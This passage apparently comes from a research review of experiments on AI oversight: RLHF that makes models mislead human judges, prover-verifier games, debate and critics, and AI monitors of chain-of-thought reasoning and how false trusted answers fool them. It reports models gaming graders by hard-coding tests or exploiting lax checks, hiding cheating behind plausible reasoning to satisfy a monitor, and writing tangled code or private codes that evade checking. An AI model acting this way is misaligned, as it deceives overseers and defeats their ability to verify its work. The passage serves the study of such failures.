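*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied a more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve.

Asking people about every training example would be too slow, so the researchers used stand-ins for human approval. For questions about long passages, one stand-in predicted people's verdicts on similar answers, and another predicted which answers Chatbot Arena users would prefer. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the task's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human judges mostly wrote a few simple tests.

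Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after this training. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and they could run the programs.

| Task | Reward during training | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Predicted verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
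| Passage questions | Predicted user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all problems, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model wrote code with fewer functions and more tangled logic, which led the judges to rely on testing instead of reading. The wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and judges could easily find its error. Training had made the code less legible and had also made testing, one of the judges' main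 skills, less useful.

Wen and colleagues also tried a type of interpretability probe that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these unplanned errors.

### Why a judge can improve legibility or corrupt it

In both experiments, a fallible judge's approval shaped the model's reward. Suppose a judge finds a wrong solution very convincing and scores it 0.9 points above the average for that problem, but scores a correct, clumsier solution only 0.6 points above. Training on approval alone would reward the wrong solution more. In the version of the prover-verifier game that worked best, the helpful prover would get −0.9 for the wrong solution and 0.6 for the correct one. The judge still makes the same mistake, but the researchers know the right answer and reverse the reward for the wrong solution.

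The other difference is that Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier after each round, while the reward in Wen's experiment stayed fixed. A trick that exploited the fixed reward would keep working until training ended.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version that separates these two differences. They rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether its solution was right or wrong, but still retrained the verifier with known answers. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but human judges' accuracy did not change significantly. This suggests that retraining protects the verifier, while tying the prover's reward to correctness makes solutions clearer to people. The human data come from another flawed pilot, so this conclusion is tentative.

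It is unclear whether rewarding correctness alone is enough to make a model checkable. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, whereas Kirchner and colleagues found that such training made solutions hard to judge. Both results are plausible because rewarding correctness encourages neither misleading answers nor clear ones. Which effect dominates may depend on how long the training runs and how much time the judges have.

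All these remedies require someone to know the right answers during training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be clear on problems with known answers will also be clear on other problems, but they did not test this.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* tests rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The reward requires neither right answers nor examples of the fault. Reasoning must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that doesn't guarantee it will help.

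For each prompt, the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward compares the probability of an output after its own reasoning with its average probability across all 16:

information reward ∝ ln(probability given its own reasoning / average probability given all 16)

If a patch has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.2 across the group, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39. The logarithm is zero if the reasoning is so generic that all 16 texts fit the patch equally well. The researchers also adjust for output length and cap the reward.

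They trained small Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks that allowed cheating. In the coding task, a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests. In the maths task, the grader accepted the right answer or any negative number. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its grader checked only whether the result compiled, so an empty statement could pass. A monitor of the same size read the prompt and the model's reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

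On the maths and Lean tasks, monitor accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on passing the task. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine, then gave an output that exploited the grader. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor reduced the monitor's accuracy further on all three tasks. In the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to satisfy the monitor while cheating, and its cheating rose again.

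The information reward kept the monitor accurate even while the model was rewarded for satisfying it. On the coding and maths tasks, the monitor ended up nearly as accurate as when the researchers used the true labels to reward reasoning that led it to the right verdict. The effect was weaker on the Lean task, where the model cheated less but did not stop.

The researchers then scored the reasoning for coverage and legibility on Emmons and colleagues' scales of 0 to 4. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, including those where the monitor was doing badly. The coverage scores varied much more:

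| Reward during training | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor approval and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The maths scores show the risk of relying on such ratings. The second and third rows differ by only 0.06, even though one model had learned to hide its cheating behind plausible reasoning and the other never cheated.

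A model might also earn the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on science questions and in some runs hinted at or explained how the reward worked. An AI judge labelled about 1% of the reasoning as deliberate gaming. But when the researchers stated in the prompt that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. The 1% figure may therefore understate how much the model adapted to the reward.

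### Monitorability as a side effect of training

Ordinary training sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor without rewarding it for that. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models on maths, coding, science and instruction-following tasks whose answers a program could check. They then added hints to test questions and measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their main score multiplies the share of influenced answers the monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer scores 0.64.

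| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Coding | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early and depended on the data. Science training made one model slightly less monitorable on science questions. The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from several checkpoints, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to look like an improvement.

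Most kinds of training steadily improved the models' ability at the tasks, but ability correlated only weakly with monitorability, and the correlation was positive or negative depending on the model and subject. The difference between the two was clearest with instruction-following data, which improved monitorability without consistently improving general ability. This data still helped when the researchers added it after 600 steps of other training.

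Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the reasoning. So a model may get better at mentioning a hint without its reasoning becoming a fuller record of how it reached the answer. They treat monitorability as a property of the model alone, but they measured it with particular monitors, and a weaker or stronger monitor might show different gains.

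### AI critics

The simplest assistance for an overseer is a critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises early experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code, though the critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so using a larger model both to do the work and to criticise it doesn't necessarily give the overseer an advantage.

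Recent AI critics still miss many flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of proposed machine-learning experiments that differed by a single planted flaw. The models often failed to choose the sound version, and the order of the two proposals affected their choices. Real proposals are probably harder to assess, since they can have several interacting weaknesses and come without a sound copy for comparison.

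A weaker model's critiques can help a stronger model improve its answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a stronger model revised its answers after reading a weaker model's critiques, which raised its first-attempt accuracy in one test from 71.7% to 75.0%. The test didn't measure whether an overseer can detect a model's faults, and a model that was hiding a fault would have no reason to fix it when criticised.

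### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate between two models as a way to oversee systems more capable than their judges. Experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the mixed results of early debate experiments. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

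Consultancy also works less well when the consultant is stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment, many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Some of debate's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with an adviser told to defend wrong answers.

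Elasky and colleagues removed this problem. One model proposed its own answer to a task, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge saw the task and the proposed answer throughout. The tasks came from programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. They scored judges with an F1 measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns below show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the task for themselves.

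| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
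| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

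Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. The need for checking fits the idea that readable evidence and overseer skill are complements. But both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the five pairings can't show how much each condition matters.

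In the three successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's own. The critic's help brought the judges to about its own level but not beyond it. This is a problem if the critic is untrustworthy, and the experiment did not include critics trying to mislead the judges.

Debate has also helped human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy slightly lowered it. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

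Carro and colleagues tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and chose the topics and judges so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken general belief. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy had no significant effect on accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

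The debate result is weaker than it looks. People's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so the debate could have produced more than half of the gain just by making them unsure. The percentages are also consistent with a group of 92 people, which would be too few to distinguish 57.6% clearly from guessing. On questions about a related subject that wasn't debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

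Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Both were already much more accurate than the human judges without debate, so they had less room to improve, and their smaller gains don't show that AI systems are worse at using a debate.

Developers can also use debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues have one model propose a solution, another criticise it, and the first reply before an AI judge decides. They describe their result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI judge's feedback. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

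### Trained oversight assistants

Critics and debaters are usually general-purpose models. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, argues that developers should train specialised oversight assistants instead. If overseers have to wait for better general-purpose models, the systems they oversee will improve at the same time. A specialised assistant could be better than people at oversight without being better at everything else.

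The argument depends on many oversight tasks being hard to do but easy to check. For example, finding a prompt that makes a model give harmful advice may take millions of attempts, but recognising the advice as harmful is much easier. An AI judge can therefore score each attempt, and developers can use the scores to train an assistant to find such prompts. Transluce has also trained a small model to describe what activates individual units in a neural network. Each description was scored by how well it predicted the unit's real activity, and the small model outperformed the much larger GPT-4.

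However, the most worrying faults may lack this property. Nobody can reliably mark an assistant's verdict as right or wrong when a reward hack fools expert programmers, or when a model may be quietly underperforming on safety research. Transluce argues that complicated faults should break down into simpler parts that people or programs can check. This may work for the late-fee patch, where an assistant could point to a constant, the test it matches and an input that gives the wrong fee. It is less convincing for judgements about motive, because the conclusion can be wrong even when every part is accurate.

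A model trained against an oversight assistant could also learn to deceive it. If developers used the assistant only for audits, the model would have less opportunity to learn the assistant's weaknesses, but developers could not use the assistant to correct the model during training.

Transluce proposes evaluating AI assistants by whether they help people answer questions about the overseen system more accurately. This would directly measure how much the assistants help, provided someone knows the correct answers.

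### Changing both sides at once

None of these experiments varied both the human judges' expertise and how the model was trained. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. Two experiments with AI overseers come closer to doing so.

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier in their game. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. A verifier with 1/10,000 made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and its prover's solutions were accurate but also hard to read. They suspect that a tiny verifier can't check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures. If the pattern is real,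 an overseer's skill affects how legible a model becomes, but a more skilled overseer doesn't always produce a more legible model.

An additional experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* is the clearest test of legibility and overseer skill together. A 7-billion-parameter model solved simple equations, and a monitor predicted from its reasoning whether the answer would be right. The researchers rewarded the model for getting the right answer while making the monitor expect a wrong one. They varied whether the model also received the information reward and whether the monitor's instructions prepared it for missing steps.

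| Model's training | Reasoning wrongly rejected, standard instructions | Reasoning wrongly rejected, instructions to allow for missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without the information reward | Nearly all | About 90% |
| With the information reward | About 80% | Almost none |

The information reward reduced wrong rejections by about 20 percentage points under the standard instructions and by about 90 under the improved ones. The reward and the improved instructions acted as complements, since either alone achieved little but together they almost eliminated wrong rejections.

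However, the improved instructions may not have made the monitor more skilled. They told it to accept reasoning that seemed incomplete, which would reduce wrong rejections even if the monitor understood no more than before. The monitor also took part in the training, so the table doesn't compare two readers of the same text. With both changes, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor.

A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model reacted very differently in the one run that combined the two changes. Leaving out steps no longer fooled the monitor, so the model moved towards a private code. The monitor rejected nearly all its reasoning, and the model did badly on the equations. Its information score was still the highest of any run, because the score measures what the model itself can predict from its reasoning. The researchers suggest calculating the score from the monitor's predictions instead,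 which would reward only reasoning that the monitor can use. They have not tested this.

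## Experiments with AI monitors of different strength

Researchers can give the same text to a weak AI monitor and a strong one, then change one piece of evidence and ask both again. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions.

Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each worked through 79 problems in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. The researchers planted no errors in them. In 130 solutions the answer was right and the reasoning sound, in 83 the answer was wrong, and in 24 the answer was right but the reasoning contained a mistake. Those 24 resemble the late-fee patch, which passes its tests even though its method is faulty.

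Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated the location of that step in all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. The physicists' labels matched those from the AI debate 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both identified a step, it was the same one only 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance, so even in the reference labels the exact locations of errors are uncertain.

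Eight models served as monitors, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written a third of the solutions. These are their results when they saw only the problem and the full solution:

| Monitor | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 0.540 |
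| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 0.844 |

Three of the monitors did little better than guessing even though all of them read the same explicit, numbered steps, so legible text did not make weak monitors reliable. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught the most errors only because it flagged nearly everything. Kimi K3 may be better than its score, since the researchers limited its thinking to save money.

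Fable 5 did best, but it missed more than a quarter of the faulty solutions. If one solution in a thousand were faulty, about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

The monitors had more trouble locating an error than suspecting one, and on average they named the right step in 26% of the faulty solutions. They did somewhat worse when they had to judge each step before seeing the next, as an overseer might if it had to stop an agent before it acted. Mean balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and they located the error in only 20% of faulty solutions. Part of this drop probably comes from the procedure, because a monitor that judges every step has more chances to raise a false alarm.

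### What a trusted answer adds

Tests of AI monitors often supply the correct answer to the problem. Yeadon and colleagues compared four levels of access:

- **No answer:** the monitor sees the problem and the solution.
- **Unverified answer:** it also sees the reference answer, with a warning that this may be wrong.
- **Trusted answer:** it sees the same answer with a statement that this is known to be correct, and a reminder that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning.
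- **Revision:** it judges the solution without the answer, then sees the trusted answer and may change its verdict.

The monitors' mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 with no answer to 0.712 with an unverified answer and 0.796 with a trusted one. They caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms, which looks like better checking of the reasoning.

Most of the gain, however, required no such checking. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution whose final answer differed from the trusted one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888. It would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers and raise no false alarms, but it would miss all 24 solutions that contained a mistake but had the right answer.

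More careful instructions couldn't fix this program. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives an example in which a solution's answer is a digit from 0 to 9 and its reasoning is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 kinds of solution. A judge who sees only the digit can sort them into ten groups, but each group contains one valid and one flawed solution that no marking scheme based on the digit alone can separate. If a second judge sees only whether the reasoning is valid, the two judges together can tell all 20 apart.

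The real monitors could read the reasoning, but the trusted answer helped them mainly where the program would also have succeeded. It raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3), so the trusted answer had no clear benefit there and may have made the monitors less accurate.

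Among all the solutions with right answers, mean balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597. The monitors passed more sound solutions but also more faulty ones. The trusted answer mostly made them less likely to flag a solution whose answer matched it, and did little to help them tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning.

The same difference appeared within each monitor's verdicts in the revision condition. When given the trusted answer, monitors flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18% of the right-answer solutions whose mistakes they had missed. They also withdrew some correct flags for faulty reasoning when the final answer matched the trusted one.

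With a trusted answer, the monitors correctly located the first mistake in 38% of faulty solutions, up from 26% without one. But they also named a later step more often. They may have worked backwards from the solution's wrong conclusion, although the experiment can't confirm this.

When a solution's final answer was wrong, giving monitors a trusted answer largely made up for differences in skill. Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of these solutions and Fable 5 flagged 99%, although their balanced accuracies without the trusted answer were 0.528 and 0.844. A trusted answer narrowed the gap in balanced accuracy between the best and worst monitors from 0.32 to 0.27, whereas an unverified answer widened it slightly, to 0.36. Comparing a solution's answer with a trusted one takes little skill, but deciding how far to rely on an answer that might be wrong may take much more.

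### When the trusted answer is false

Yeadon and colleagues then changed the trusted answer without changing the solution. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer (95% interval 60 to 71), and 39 points lower than when they were given no trusted answer.

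The table compares each monitor's performance with its own performance when it saw no answer. The true-answer column is derived from the differences that Yeadon and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Change in flagging with the true answer (points) | Change with a false answer that matches the solution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +1 | −18 |
| Qwen3-32B | +33 | −23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +50 | −24 |
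| Llama 3.3 70B | +23 | −59 |
| Grok 4.3 | +52 | −27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +15 | −57 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +15 | −64 |

The true answer helped the two best monitors only a little, mainly because they already caught most of these errors, but the false answer made them miss far more. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions when it was given no answer and 19.2% when it was given the false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. Both monitors did worse with the false answer than Qwen2.5-72B, the least suspicious of the weaker monitors tested, did with no answer (36.6%).

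These figures show that greater skill did not protect a monitor from bad evidence. They don't show that stronger monitors are more easily misled, because a monitor that catches more errors also has more correct detections to lose.

The monitors passed some flawed solutions even though they were able to find the mistakes. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer identified the exact step containing the mistake. When given the true answer, it passed the solution in only 2 of those cases, but when given the false answer, it passed 98 (55%).

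A false answer could also make sound reasoning look faulty. For 50 sound solutions, the researchers gave the monitor another model's wrong answer to the same problem and presented it as correct. The flagging rate rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the error in a middle step instead of the conclusion. A person reading its report would see a specific error attributed to a sound step.

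Relying on a trusted answer can be rational, because if the answer is certainly right, a solution that reaches it is more likely to be sound. But trusted answers are sometimes wrong by accident. Of 99 benchmark questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. Passing tests might mislead a code monitor in a similar way, although this experiment didn't include code.

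The result for false answers is firmer than the result for right answers that hide mistakes, because it compares verdicts on the same solutions. The other result depends on only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. Many of the mistakes in the 24 solutions were also harmless. Eight were in exploratory work or were corrected by the model, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the answer.

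The argument for the right answer failed in only two of the 24 solutions. One of those two problems asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, and the question was about frequency. A monitor that passed some of the other 22 solutions may have missed little that an overseer would care about.

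All the errors were ordinary mistakes, and no model was trying to evade a monitor. The experiment therefore shows how a test can overstate a monitor's ability to check reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often these monitors would catch sabotage.

### Whether weak or strong monitors gain more from reasoning

All of Yeadon's monitors could read the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning helped each one. In *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?*, Algaba, Carlon and colleagues (2026) studied how well readers can use summaries or full reasoning to predict whether a model's answer is correct. According to Yeadon and colleagues, how much the summaries and the full reasoning each helped varied substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could see the prompt.

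The effect of legible evidence therefore depended on the overseer's skill. That alone doesn't show whether the two are complements or substitutes, because the effect could grow or shrink as skill increases. Yeadon and colleagues also point out that a reader can predict whether an answer is correct partly from how difficult the question looks, so some of what appears to be skill at reading the explanation may be skill at judging the question's difficulty.

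*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports results for two monitors of different strength. The assistants could learn of a preference from the user or through a tool, and sometimes adjusted their answers to suit it. Each monitor scored every transcript from 0 to 100 for how likely it was that the assistant had made such an adjustment. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen transcript with an adjustment than to one without, so guessing gives 0.5.

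| Monitor | Gain in AUROC from adding the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 0.020 to 0.027 in all four conditions |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (stronger) | 0.010 to 0.019 when the preference came from the user; no clear gain when it came through a tool |

The weaker monitor gained more, as one would expect if readable reasoning partly substitutes for skill. A ceiling on scores doesn't explain the stronger monitor's smaller gain, since its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.73 with the reasoning. But this is weak evidence for substitution, because the gains are tiny and the results cover only two monitors and one kind of behaviour.

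*Monitoring Monitorability* found signs of the opposite relation, since a weak monitor benefited more from extra thinking when it had access to the chain of thought. Both results could be right. When the model mentions the user's preference in its reasoning, a weak monitor can see what a strong one could infer from the answer, but a long argument may only help a monitor that has time to work through it.

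Another way to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the reader's skill is to keep the same monitor and vary the model that wrote the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used Phi-3-mini, a small language model, to look for wrong solutions among several stronger models' answers to maths problems. The researchers had inserted errors into some of the wrong solutions, and the others contained errors the models had made themselves.

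| Model that wrote the solution | Inserted errors caught | Natural errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.7% | 73.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.2% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2% | 34.9% |

The five models look about equally easy to check when the errors are inserted. But Phi-3-mini caught more than twice as many natural errors in QwQ-32B's solutions as in gpt-oss-120b's. The gap may reflect how the models write, or gpt-oss-120b's mistakes may be subtler. Either way, a developer who had tested this monitor only on inserted errors would have greatly overestimated how well it could check gpt-oss-120b.

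### Scoring legibility and coverage with an AI grader

Testing every monitor on every model takes a lot of work, so Emmons and colleagues score the reasoning text itself, using an AI grader with a written rubric for each of their 0-to-4 scales.

A legibility score of 0 means the text is unintelligible or in a different language from the prompt, 2 means a reader can understand only parts of it, and 4 means it is easy to follow throughout. A coverage score of 0 means none of the necessary steps are present, 2 means several important ones are missing, and 4 means the text contains everything the user would need to reach the same output. The text doesn't lose marks for being long or exploring wrong approaches, as long as the necessary reasoning is there and the reader can find it.

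The grader scores only correct answers to hard problems. A model that fails may write confused reasoning because the problem is too hard for it, so scoring failures would mix up how well the model does the task with how openly it shows its method.

To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues damaged good reasoning in known ways. When they translated text into an invented language, encoded it, or swapped words for nonsense, legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less. When they removed paragraphs or an important step, coverage fell, while legibility often stayed high. The grader can therefore detect the kinds of damage they tested, but they acknowledge that models' reasoning may become unreadable in other ways, in which case the scores could be too high.

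They then scored five models from 2025 on science, maths and puzzle benchmarks. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Later models may do worse. Wang, Low and colleagues expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

One of the five was gpt-oss-120b, the model whose natural errors Phi-3-mini usually missed. It scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The two results come from different problems, and Emmons and colleagues scored only correct solutions, but the results would be compatible even without these differences. Legibility scores measure whether a person could follow the reasoning, and an error that is easy to read can still be hard to recognise.

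The scores assume an unaided person with the user's abilities, so they are only a lower bound on how legible the reasoning is to stronger readers, who may know German, decode shorthand or supply a missing step. A low score is an early warning that people are losing access to the reasoning, but a capable monitor might still understand it.

The bound doesn't cover readers weaker than the imagined user or a reader's ability to notice faults. The security jury that Li and colleagues tested had all the material it needed but still rarely marked an incorrect analysis as incorrect, a failure that a perfect legibility score would not have predicted.

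Directly measuring what a monitor detects avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes 13 such evaluations across 24 test environments. Each result depends partly on the monitor's skill, so a developer who changes monitors has to run the tests again. The text scores are much easier to repeat and are probably most useful for noticing when a change in training has made reasoning less readable.

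Emmons and colleagues scored full chains of thought, which many overseers never see. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries shown to users of Claude models contain only about a fifth as much text as the full reasoning. One summary in the paper covered only how to format the answer and left out all the mathematics, so high coverage in the full reasoning would not help someone reading that summary.

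But a short summary can keep an important clue about how a model reached its answer. In 9 of 18 maths solutions by Claude Opus 4.8, the answer appeared in the full reasoning before its derivation, which may mean that the derivation was a justification added afterwards. In 8 of those 9 cases, the answer also appeared early in the summary.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A model's reasoning can score high on both legibility and coverage without mentioning what influenced its answer. Researchers often test for this omission by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and checking whether a model that chooses that option mentions the hint.

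In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words associated with the hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
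| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

An overseer who read only the answers would find a mention of the hint in about 33% of cases, compared with about 88% for one who read the reasoning. In roughly one case in eight, neither text contains even a keyword that an overseer could notice.

The models differed greatly in where they mentioned the hint. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases, compared with 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers mentioned a hint, although its reasoning did so 93.0% of the time. The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint was improperly obtained information, such as a leaked answer key, they most often mentioned it only in the reasoning (62.7%).

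These counts are rough. The keywords include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model might use without referring to the hint, especially in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. A model might also refer to the hint in words the search didn't cover. Some models would have given the same wrong answer without a hint, so the hint didn't necessarily influence the answer in all 10,506 cases. Young notes that changing the method used to classify reasoning can change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

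Mentioning a hint also discloses less than admitting to using it. A model could write "the leaked key says C, but I'll work this out myself", then choose C because of the key. Young's method would count this as acknowledging the hint.

The results are still far more encouraging than those from the thyroid experiment, where models almost never mentioned that a patient's sex had affected their diagnosis. This may be because a hint that names an answer is conspicuous, so a model is likely to discuss it, while one entry among 22 in a medical record can shift a judgement slightly without the model discussing it. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark that Yeadon and colleagues cite, also found that monitoring worked less well when an inserted cue mainly affected the final response than when a condition shaped the steps leading to it.

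In the experiment on user preferences, both monitors were worse at detecting a preference's influence for the combinations of model and condition in which assistants more often followed the preference without mentioning it. The correlation between omission rate and detection was −0.54 for the stronger monitor and −0.78 for the weaker one. The weaker monitor may depend more on assistants stating the influence outright, although a correlation across 32 combinations can't establish that.

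Even when a text includes every important step, a reader may not be able to tell which steps those are. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by how much including it changed the model's expected reward, which they estimated by sampling. They found that a step's wording only partly reveals its importance. For example, a reader might focus on a confidently worded calculation when an assumption mentioned in passing affected the answer more.

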